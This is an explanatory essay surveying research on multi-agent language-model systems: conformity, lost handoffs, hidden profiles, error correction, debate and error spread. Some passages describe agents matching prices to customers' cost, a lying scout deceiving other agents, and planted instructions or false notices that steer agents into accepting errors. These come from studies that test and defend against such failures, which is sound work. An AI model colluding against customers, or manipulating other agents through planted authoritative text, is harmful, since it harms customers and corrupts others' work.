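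Shared resources make the problem worse. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often is a reasonable way for one agent to get a place if the others ask less often, but when every agent does it, the requests overwhelm the system.

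Anthropic's researchers say that agents often act alike where people would do many different things, so when one agent makes a bad decision, many others probably make it too. The researchers expect agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because those agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run the same model. Their examples are striking cases from Anthropic's own experiments and don't measure how often conformity does harm.

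Some forms of similarity make coordination easier. In Anthropic's pricing game, competing sellers matched one another's prices to the penny, even after the researchers removed private messaging and left only a public list of prices. The matching benefited the sellers but not their customers. Copies can also learn to differ, as when agents searching for security flaws with a shared forum came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic suggests using such forums to agree on rules, but says their success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

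### Sixteen agents and a hidden flag

The best-known argument for mixed teams comes from *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent saw one sixteenth of a hidden national flag, taken from a random position. The agents exchanged guesses and reasons and tried to name the country, which was one of 28. Unlike copies that vote on the same prompt, these agents had different evidence.

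The researchers first varied the size of groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents talked in pairs, and the score was the share that ended with the right country. The score peaked with 16 agents. According to Shaw's NTT Research post *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, it stayed about level at 32 agents and then declined as the groups grew to 128.

The kind of failure changed with group size. With four agents, roughly 30 per cent of runs ended with nearly all of them agreeing on the wrong country. With 128 agents this never happened, but nearly 60 per cent of runs ended with the group split into camps. In one example where the flag was France's, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

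Pavlova and Tanaka attribute this to which pieces the agents happen to receive. Suppose 30 per cent of pieces clearly point to the right country and 5 per cent clearly point to a rival. In a group of four, there is a 24 per cent chance that no agent holds a piece pointing to the right country, and the group may then settle on an answer by chance. In a group of 16, that chance is below 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one agent holds a misleading piece rises from 19 per cent with four agents to 56 per cent with 16 and 96 per cent with 64. An agent with seemingly clear evidence rarely changes its mind, so both answers keep their supporters.

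Misleading pieces alone don't explain why accuracy falls in large groups. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, average accuracy never declines as the group grows. It peaks, at 32 agents, only when the researchers use the mix of evidence measured in the actual runs. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only about 40 runs at each size, and Shaw notes that the number 16 is specific to this task, language model and way of communicating.

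To test the effect of diversity, Pavlova and Tanaka used groups of eight agents who could all see each other's current guesses. They replaced GPT-4o agents one by one with GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, and ran each combination 30 times. The best teams contained both models. When the two models worked alone on the same pieces, they were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a flag that the piece ruled out. GPT-5.4 was better at using other agents' guesses to think of other countries that fit its own piece, while GPT-4o tended either to keep its answer or to copy another agent's.

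NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a press release, turns this into advice for companies and states that teams of diverse models outperform uniform ones. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it mixed two models from one company on one artificial task. Pavlova and Tanaka themselves warn against applying their findings directly to deployed swarms.

### What mixing costs

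Results on other tasks conflict. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams that made the same total number of model calls and found that mixed teams consistently did better than larger numbers of identical agents. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) found that adding different models nearly always lowered the score, often below that of the best model alone. It became more likely that at least one model had the right answer, but the systems couldn't reliably identify which one. In contrast, voting among copies of the best single model raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 29.4 to 32.2 per cent.

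Arithmetic shows how both results can occur. Suppose the best available model is right 80 per cent of the time, and a developer adds two others, with the errors of all three independent of one another. If both added models are right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of the three is right 82.6 per cent of the time. If they are right only 65 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than using the best model alone. If the errors are correlated, the added models have to be more accurate still. Mixing therefore works best with models of similar ability that fail on different questions, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the most accurate models are the least likely to do so.

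Mixing different models can make teamwork harder when agents have to work together as well as vote. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put three agents into a game as a warrior, a forager and a miner, and scored their coordination separately from the basic tasks. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the same models did when each played with its own copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average, possibly because models differ in how they write messages and how far ahead they plan, and so first have to adjust to one another. However, most mixed teams did better on the basic tasks, and five of the six finished within 0.8 points of the uniform teams overall.

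## Whether information survives the passage between agents

Copies that divide a task each have only their own context, so they depend on what they tell one another. An agent with 150,000 tokens in its context may send a report of 500 tokens.

The sender has to guess which 500 tokens will matter before the successor has started work. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks too long for one context, researchers tell the agent to write its successor a concise summary of key decisions, important constraints and critical data. The system then deletes nearly everything else.

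Some decisions never reach the summary because the sender didn't notice making them. Suppose the agent that reads the shopkeeper's sales file finds a few blank amounts and treats them as zero. The agent that adds up the monthly sales receives zeros that look like recorded amounts, so it has no reason to ask about them.

Agents can fail to pass on even plain facts. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator gave coding work to a subagent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote in each request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had the name of a data field that the program needed but never sent it. On compliance tasks, builds with such an omission averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of omission is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the subagent had written the code.

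### Cognition's two game builders

In June 2025 Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, advised developers to avoid the problem by keeping the work in one agent. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that goes up and down. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the two.

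Yan argues that sending both subagents the original request is not enough to solve this, because in a real product the request usually develops over a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have looked things up before dividing the work. Any detail from those earlier steps could change what an assignment means, so Yan's first principle is to share full traces.

Even when two subagents have the same full trace, they can choose different visual styles if they work at the same time, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". A single agent avoids such conflicts because it can see its own earlier choices.

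Yan's example is invented and the essay contains no measurements, but pairs of coding agents in CooperBench later made conflicting assumptions in much the same way. Cursor's redesigned swarm suggests that agents can split the work successfully if planners make the shared decisions first, at least when the answers to most questions are in a detailed manual.

Ten months later, Cognition had partly changed its advice. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still rejects groups in which several agents write code in parallel, but reports success when one agent writes and others advise it. In one arrangement, a small model can consult a larger one. Cognition found that the small model was bad at choosing what to tell the larger one, so Cognition now has it send a copy of its whole context and ask a broad question such as "what should I do?".

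Code review worked best with the opposite policy, in which the reviewer starts with no shared context and sees only the changes to the code. Yan thinks this helps because the reviewer has less text to work through and can question instructions that the programmer accepted. The programmer then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which complaints to act on. How much context to share therefore depends on whether the second agent is meant to continue the first one's reasoning or challenge it.

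Devin can also manage other copies of itself. Yan reports that managers assume their subagents know what the managers know, and that subagents don't pass on discoveries other subagents need unless Cognition does extra work to make them. In 2025 Yan expected agents to learn to share information with each other as a by-product of getting better at talking to people. By 2026 Yan attributed these failures to a lack of training with other agents, as Brown and Epoch AI do.

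### Summaries of summaries

A long task may pass through many agents, each starting from the previous one's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what such a chain loses. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as one requiring two dials to match the settings shown by two lamps. Each game was worth five marks. The layout changed with every attempt, so only the rules were worth passing on.

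In the basic comparison, one agent made eight attempts and remembered everything. In the chain, eight agents made one attempt each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after two and a half to four attempts. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, later agents in the chain won 65 per cent of their games, while the single agent won 82 per cent of its later attempts.

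Notes of 300 characters were long enough to hold the rules. Liu's own notes fitted within that length, and every model that received them averaged at least 4.6 marks out of five. To find where the loss arose, Liu added two more conditions. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four attempts, on the ten games where its chain did worst compared with the single agent.

| What the player has from earlier attempts | Marks out of 5 |
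|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the full record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all attempts | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record scored as well as the agent that had made the attempts, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. An agent may be able to find a rule only by comparing several attempts. For example, if a lamp blinks just before the second attempt ends, the player has no reason to mention it, so when a lamp blinks again in the fifth attempt, nobody knows that it happened before.

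Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, barely changed the scores. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

The table exaggerates the loss because Liu chose the games where it was largest. Over all 56 games, letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost, or about 61 per cent. The games are small and artificial, and Liu hasn't published the code. The result is still relevant to many real systems, since any agent that keeps a running summary is writing summaries of summaries.

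### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents that talk freely can also fail to share what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B. All four know three merits of A and one merit of B, and each knows one further merit of B that the others don't. Each agent prefers A because it knows three merits of A and only two of B, although the group together knows five merits of B. If the agents voted before any discussion, they would all wrongly choose A.

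Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The table shows how each agent's count changes as agents reveal their private merits, with A's merits first.

| Agents who have revealed their private merit | Count for an agent who has | Count for an agent who hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3–2 |
| 1 | 3–2 | 3–3 |
| 2 | 3–3 | 3–4 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 3–5 | – |

At least three agents must mention their private merit before all four prefer B. If each agent mentions one of the five merits it knows at random, the chance of this is about 3 per cent. The other remarks repeat what everyone knows, and the repetition can look like growing agreement. No agent knows which of its merits is private, so it has no special reason to mention that one.

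Stasser and Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 to study human groups. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of later experiments found that groups spent much more time discussing shared facts than private ones and chose correctly far less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

Groups of language models from 2025 did worse than groups of people. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such decisions. In one of them, residents must flee to a hill or to one of two towns. Everyone knows that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill, but only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water towards the bridge to one of the towns. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with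 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 23.3 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 73.3 per cent when the model had all the facts.

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues then made every agent share all its facts in its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. The agents could evidently weigh the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed because agents didn't share what they knew. The gap is partly so large because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write most of the tasks and kept those that it solved with all the facts and failed without them.

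Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026, in which groups of four copies made decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Each model went through 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of the two options at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

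Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide, and the best model has overcome most of the problem on tasks of this kind. Anthropic says results improve with a model's intelligence. But models that did almost equally well alone differed greatly in groups, and HiddenBench also showed no reliable link between individual and group accuracy. Anthropic doesn't say what Mythos 5's agents did differently, so it isn't clear whether they volunteered more facts or gave more weight to what others told them.

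In hidden-profile tasks, the shared facts are chosen to favor the wrong answer. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code, and identified the smallest set of facts needed to answer each question. Splitting those facts among several agents lowered success by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. Losses therefore also occur with material that was not designed to mislead.

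Park and colleagues also trained a small model to talk with copies of itself, rewarding only the final decision. On 40 financial questions for teams of four, a team size that this set of training questions didn't include, its score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 per cent. The share of runs in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent, although the training didn't reward speaking. This supports the view that training can teach cooperation, but GPT-5.5 graded both the training and the test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-5.5 scores highly.

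### When the facts arrive and the answer is still wrong

Even if agents share every fact, they still have to put the facts together. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 computing tasks in which each agent held an equal share of the data. In the easiest ten, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. The next ten, such as computing running totals, depend mainly on neighbouring shares. The hardest ten, such as sorting a list, may require data from every agent.

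The researchers ran 1,620 experiments using groups of 2 to 100 copies, three open models and three ways of communicating. The score is the share of agents that submitted the right answer.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to everyone | 40.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Messages to chosen agents | 38.9% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Shared files | 31.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% |
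| All experiments | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek's score fell from 62 per cent on the easiest tasks to 12 per cent on the hardest, and from 61 per cent with two agents to 18 per cent with a hundred. Larger groups also had more data to process, which made the task harder even for a single agent. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS agent with all the data scored 80 per cent when given two agents' worth and 27 per cent when given 50 agents' worth. Groups of those sizes still did much worse, at 41 per cent and zero.

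The agents organised their messages to suit the task. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, and when they had to sort a list, they all wrote to one another. The researchers conclude that agents gather enough information but can't combine it. In one run, the agents had all the data but submitted 619 when the correct answer was 620.

That conclusion fits only some of the failures. The most common problem, found in 37 per cent of the runs that the researchers classified, was that agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One answered after hearing from 28 of 100. Agents ended with conflicting answers in 30 per cent of the classified runs, and made wrong calculations from complete data in 29 per cent. Some runs had more than one of these problems. The agents also could not run code, which would have made it easy to sort a list or add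 up numbers once they had the data.

HiddenBench's agents did very well as soon as they had all the facts, which seems to contradict Silo-Bench, but their task was much easier. They weighed a handful of facts, while Silo-Bench's agents had to do exact calculations over long lists. Silo-Bench's agents also knew from their prompts that none of them could solve the task alone, so they asked for data, whereas HiddenBench's agents had no warning that anything was missing.

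### Believing a lone witness

A private fact is useful only if the other agents believe the one that reports it. Anthropic tested the opposite danger, that an agent will believe a false report. The agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scouts, computer scripts that each reported on part of the world. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate, and Anthropic didn't warn the agent that any source might be unreliable. Because the scouts' areas overlapped, a false report would sooner or later contradict an honest one.

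Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time however often the scout lied. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent when the scout lied most often. Newer models generally did better across four scenarios.

Making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles, where each agent must accept a fact that only one other agent reports. It would also make it easier for the lying scout to deceive them. Suppose half of all lone reports are true, and an agent believes a fixed share of them regardless of their content. If it believes 80 per cent, it judges 80 per cent of the true reports and 20 per cent of the false ones correctly, so it is right half the time overall. If it believes only 20 per cent, it is still right half the time.

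An agent can do better only by telling the two kinds of report apart. In a hidden profile, the fact that only one agent holds is new to the others but doesn't conflict with anything they have seen. The lying scout's reports conflict with what other scouts saw for themselves. An agent that notices this difference can accept the first kind of report and question the second, and Mythos 5's success on both tests shows that a model can do both. But this method fails when only one agent can see the place in question, and developers divide up work so that agents look at different places. Anthropic notes that human societies add other safeguards, such as reputations and courts, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

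### What it costs to share everything

Giving every agent everyone's full trace removes the need to guess what matters, but it takes many more tokens than sharing summaries. Suppose ten agents each produce 20,000 tokens. Each agent would have to read 180,000 tokens from the other nine, which together with its own work would fill a 200,000-token context. The group would read 1.8 million tokens in total, compared with 45,000 if each agent sent the others a 500-token summary. With a hundred agents, the full traces would no longer fit in a 200,000-token context.

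A full transcript can also make decisions worse. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave the decisive facts to some agents and only background documents to others. The final decision-maker was right 21 per cent of the time when it read everyone's messages, and 69 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the messages from agents without those facts. The researchers knew which messages to remove, but a real group would have to work that out.

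As a compromise, Liu suggests keeping the full record in storage and showing it only to the agent that writes the next summary, so that other agents keep short contexts. The writer still has to read a record that grows with the task, so the method uses more tokens at every handoff and stops working when the record no longer fits in the writer's context.

Shared files and common boards let agents look up what they need, but only if one agent has written the fact down and another thinks to look for it. In Silo-Bench, shared files were clearly worst for DeepSeek but fell between the two kinds of messaging for GPT-OSS and Qwen. When two agents wrote to the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one. But Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises experiments in which a shared pool of messages protected groups when researchers deliberately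 damaged an agent's memory.

Forums seem to work best when agents don't need one another's posts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. An agent that missed a post didn't damage the others' work. With Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the flaws the forum group found lay outside it. Within the core code, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

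A board that keeps everything eventually becomes as long as a full transcript, so someone has to decide what to delete. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that neither rarity nor relevance is a safe rule for choosing what to keep in a group's memory. A rule that favours rare facts would protect the private merits of option B, but also a lone false report just as well.

The easiest remedy is to change the order of the conversation. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and repeated this for two rounds before anyone voted. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80 per cent without telling the agents that they held different information. Those agents each had a short list of facts, whereas an agent with a long contract must first find the sentence that matters. When Park and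 colleagues gave teams the original documents instead of the extracted facts, success fell by a further 19.9 points.

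## Whether mistakes spread or are caught

Even an agent that has received every fact it needs can make a mistake, and the agents after it will build on the result. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chain then succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If a checker repairs half of the errors before the next step begins, each step is right 97.5 per cent of the time and the chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten raises the chain's success rate to about 90 per cent.

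| Errors repaired | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 95% |

Whether more agents help therefore depends on how well the group checks its work. Each agent that adds a step also adds a chance of error. A group that repairs 90% of its errors can do a 100-step job about as reliably as a group that repairs 50% does a 20-step job.

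### When a checker doesn't help

A checker can also reject good work, like the agent that rejected the right answer of 49 hours in the painting problem. Let p be the chance that a step is right, c the share of wrong steps that the checker repairs, and f the share of right steps that it spoils. After the check, the step is right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

A checker helps only if it repairs more wrong steps than it spoils right ones. This means (1 − p)c must be greater than pf, where p is the share of steps the workers get right, c is the share of wrong steps the checker repairs, and f is the share of right steps it spoils. If p is 95 per cent, there are 19 right steps for every wrong one, so c must be more than 19 times f. A checker that spoils 2 per cent of right steps must then repair more than 38 per cent of wrong ones, and one that spoils 5 per cent must repair more than 95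 per cent. The required repair rate rises as workers become more accurate. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, a checker that spoils 1 per cent of right steps must repair 99 per cent of wrong ones to break even.

This arithmetic also assumes the checker is equally likely to notice any error. A copy of the worker probably isn't, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three errors in five are slips and the other two come from a misconception the model learned in training. A checking copy repairs 90 per cent of the slips but accepts every misconception. The 20-step chain then succeeds 63 per cent of the time. A second checking copy raises that to 66 per cent, and further copies cannot raise it above 67 per cent.

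Other blind spots come from the context. An agent given a wrong assumption in its instructions may never check it, whereas a reviewer with an empty context might, as Cognition found with code. But an empty context doesn't help catch errors that come from the weights. To catch those, a group needs a test, a source it can consult, or a model that fails on different questions.

### Discussions that end in the wrong answer

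Many developers have agents discuss their answers, hoping they will notice one another's mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents miss those mistakes. Teams of three, five or seven agents answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, or wrote short programs. In most of the experiments, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds it read the others' answers, confidence and reasons, and could change its answer. The discussion ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose an answer.

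The teams got 3,543 of 7,300 tasks wrong. The researchers analysed the 3,211 failed discussions that went beyond the first round and labelled each with one or more types of failure. Failures of recovery, in which the group doesn't repair an error or loses a correction, appeared in 94.9 per cent. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing before anyone has verified the answer, appeared in 83.4 per cent. The most common specific failure, at 62.1 per cent, was keeping a wrong view of the question after a correction or a better reading had come up.

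The figure of 94.9 per cent is not very surprising, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The researchers therefore also examined 500 discussions that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. The table compares these successful discussions with failed ones on the same six sets of questions, which exclude programming.

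| Kind of error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early (part of consensus) | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question (part of recovery) | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made mistakes of reasoning and evidence as often as failed ones, but they usually recovered from them. The size of the other differences between successful and failed groups is uncertain because of how the discussions were labelled. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling. Its prompt for failed discussions was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while its prompt for successful ones left out the outcome, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large differences. Three people each labelled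 the same 200 failed discussions, and the automatic labels' agreement with theirs was 0.91 for the broad categories, where 1 is perfect, but this check didn't cover the successful discussions.

Many discussions got worse in the second round, when the agents first read one another's answers, and the number of errors peaked in that round. Mistakes of reasoning and evidence made up a smaller share of the errors than in the first round, but agents began to settle on answers that nobody had verified, and they often failed to correct these answers in later rounds. They also grew more confident as they talked, by 5.5 percentage points when the group ended up right and by 10.5 when it ended up wrong. Average confidence in the last round was 93 per cent in the right groups and 89 per cent in the wrong ones, so confidence was a poor guide to which groups to believe.

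Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.4 per cent for groups that kept talking. Easy questions produce quick agreement, so this gap doesn't show that talking does harm. A fairer comparison is between the start and end of the same discussions, where the first-round majority was right 39 per cent of the time and the final answer 56 per cent. Part of the gain came from medical questions, on which agents often reasoned without giving a definite answer, but accuracy also rose on four of the other five question sets. It fell on ethics, from 70.5 to 61.5 per cent, perhaps because the agents had no evidence that could settle the questions.

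Discussion did more good than harm overall, but the groups often rejected a right answer that only a minority held. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 5.8 per cent of discussions, while the group overrode a correct minority in 13.5 per cent.

Increasing the group size from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning mistakes became less common, but the share of discussions in which a correct minority prevailed fell from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent, and the share in which the group overrode it rose from 11.4 to 17.7 per cent. The larger groups also included models that the smaller groups did not have, so size was not the only difference between them.

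The agents ran open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, most of them small and all far behind the best models of autumn 2026. Stronger models may suppress fewer right answers. In Anthropic's group decisions, for example, Mythos 5 usually chose correctly even though some of the decisive facts were known to only one agent.

### Debate and the vote that follows it

A debate among agents usually ends in a vote, so gains from the vote can be mistaken for gains from the debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that groups sometimes did better without debate. On CommonSenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, debate always lowered their accuracy. Even groups with more strong models than weak ones didn't always benefit from debate.

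Pitre and colleagues attribute these losses to agents that abandon right answers after reading their peers' responses. This can lower accuracy even when agents with wrong answers are more likely to switch. Suppose 70 out of 100 agents start with the right answer. If 20 per cent of the wrong agents switch to the right answer and 10 per cent of the right agents switch to a wrong one, the group gains six right answers and loses seven, so its accuracy falls from 70 to 69 per cent.

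*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of the debate from that of the vote and attributes most of the gains to the vote. The reasoning rests on the idea of a martingale, a quantity whose expected value in the next round equals its present value. If pₜ is the chance that an agent is right in round t, then

E[pₜ | all earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁.

A particular debate can go well or badly, but on average another round changes nothing.

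In a simplified example, five agents answer a question, and three of them are right. They can't tell which arguments are sound, so in the next round each adopts one of the five answers at random. Each agent then has a 60 per cent chance of being right, so the expected number of right agents is still three. But a vote before this round would always choose the right answer, while a vote after it does so only 68 per cent of the time. If the agents repeat this until all five agree, they settle on the right answer 60 per cent of the time.

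The same copying would remove the gain in accuracy expected from majority voting under Condorcet's theorem. If five independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Copying one another until they agreed would reduce that to 70 per cent, the same as a single voter.

In tests with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, debate often made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Over five rounds, the agents' average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four of seven tasks. It fell from 77 to 73 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, from 54 to 49 on another arithmetic test, and from 49 to 40 on formal logic. It rose by a point on CommonSenseQA, so the losses Wynn and colleagues saw on that test must depend on the models or on how the debate works.

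The martingale argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This is plausible if the agents have only opinions to compare. If one of them can point to a calculation or document that the others can check, the right answer should be more persuasive. That may explain why the discussions that Pitre and colleagues recorded improved on the first-round majority, since some of their agents could look things up.

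### Planting a fault on purpose

When a group fails on its own, it is hard to tell which mistake was responsible. Researchers can avoid this problem with fault injection, in which they plant a known fault and watch what the agents do with it. Engineers already use this method to test systems that need to be dependable. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives a practical reason for using it on groups of agents: many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

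In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems by changing agents' prompts, rewriting their output or sending messages to the wrong place. MetaGPT wrote short programs, CAMEL's pair of agents shopped on a simulated website, and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. In Table-Critic, a judge reviews the first agent's reasoning and starts a round of criticism and revision if it finds an error.

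Each system's score was the number of tasks it solved with the fault divided by the number it solved without the fault. The researchers ran every experiment with GPT-5 and again with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. The table shows some of the results.

| Planted fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact in an agent's output | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| A plan that agents can't carry out | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
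| A prompt that mixes two roles | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
| A prompt to trust another agent completely, plus errors in that agent's work | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |
| The same | MetaGPT and CAMEL | 0% | 0% |

How far a fault spread depended partly on the system. An unworkable plan did great damage in MetaGPT, where each stage builds on the one before, but Table-Critic, which can return to an earlier answer and revise it, kept more than 89 per cent of its successes. When the researchers deleted vital information, CAMEL kept about 67 per cent and MetaGPT more than 90, because MetaGPT's agents could find it in their shared pool of messages. Duplicate and circular messages hardly affected MetaGPT, since an ordinary program filters them out.

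Each system did a different kind of task, so the task may explain some of the differences between systems. The researchers also ran each task only once, and a system that solved a task by luck might have failed on a second run even without any fault. This matters most for CAMEL, which solved only 33 to 38 per cent of its tasks to begin with.

GPT-5 handled false facts and bad plans better than DeepSeek-V3 in MetaGPT, where it could compare them with the original task. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Table-Critic when the researchers told the judge to trust the first agent unconditionally and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and accepted the errors in about 94 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the reasoning, which led to a revision that corrected the answer.

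A more obedient model can therefore be more likely to fail when its instructions are wrong and its own doubts are the only remaining check. Disobedience still isn't a good safeguard, because a judge that ignores bad instructions by accident may also ignore good ones, and in the other two systems both models failed completely. Jia and colleagues recommend that agents follow instructions but stop or object when the instructions contradict the evidence. Few developers would tell a judge to trust a worker unconditionally, but a milder phrase such as "the researcher has already confirmed these figures" might have a similar effect.

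### How one outdated notice reached everyone

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single false statement spreads. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's system instructions. They tested six frameworks, with groups of three or four agents that included a reviewer. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2 per cent did in the sixth, LangChain. The reviewers probably missed the error because they mostly saw work that other agents had already based on the notice.

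In the two frameworks that put a manager in charge, the false statement reached every agent when it started with the manager, but only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other when it started with a worker. A manager can filter its workers' mistakes, which fits Kim and colleagues' estimate that errors grow 4.4-fold under an orchestrator and 17.2-fold among independent agents.

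False statements spread much less when they lacked the authority of an instruction. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims corrupted the final product in at most about 12 per cent of runs in every setting except one set of MetaGPT runs, where the figure was 47 per cent. An out-of-date line in a project file that every agent loads at the start would be an everyday counterpart to the notice, and could do more damage than a mistake that one agent makes in conversation.

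Xie and colleagues also describe the spread with a model like those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the error, a share δ of which drop it in each round. In the second term, each message from an agent with the error has a probability β of persuading a reader that doesn't have it yet. While few agents hold the error, it grows if βρ is greater than δ. The number ρ measures how densely messages connect the group. It is n − 1 if all n agents read one another, and the square root of n − 1 if one manager exchanges messages with n − 1 workers.

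Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. Among three peers, βρ is 0.2, which is below δ, so the error tends to die out. Among five peers, βρ is 0.4, so the error spreads, even though each agent is no more likely to accept an error from any one peer. If the five agents instead communicate only through a manager, who is one of the five, βρ is 0.2 again, and the group would need more than ten agents for the error to grow. Connections that help facts reach the agents that need them also help mistakes spread.

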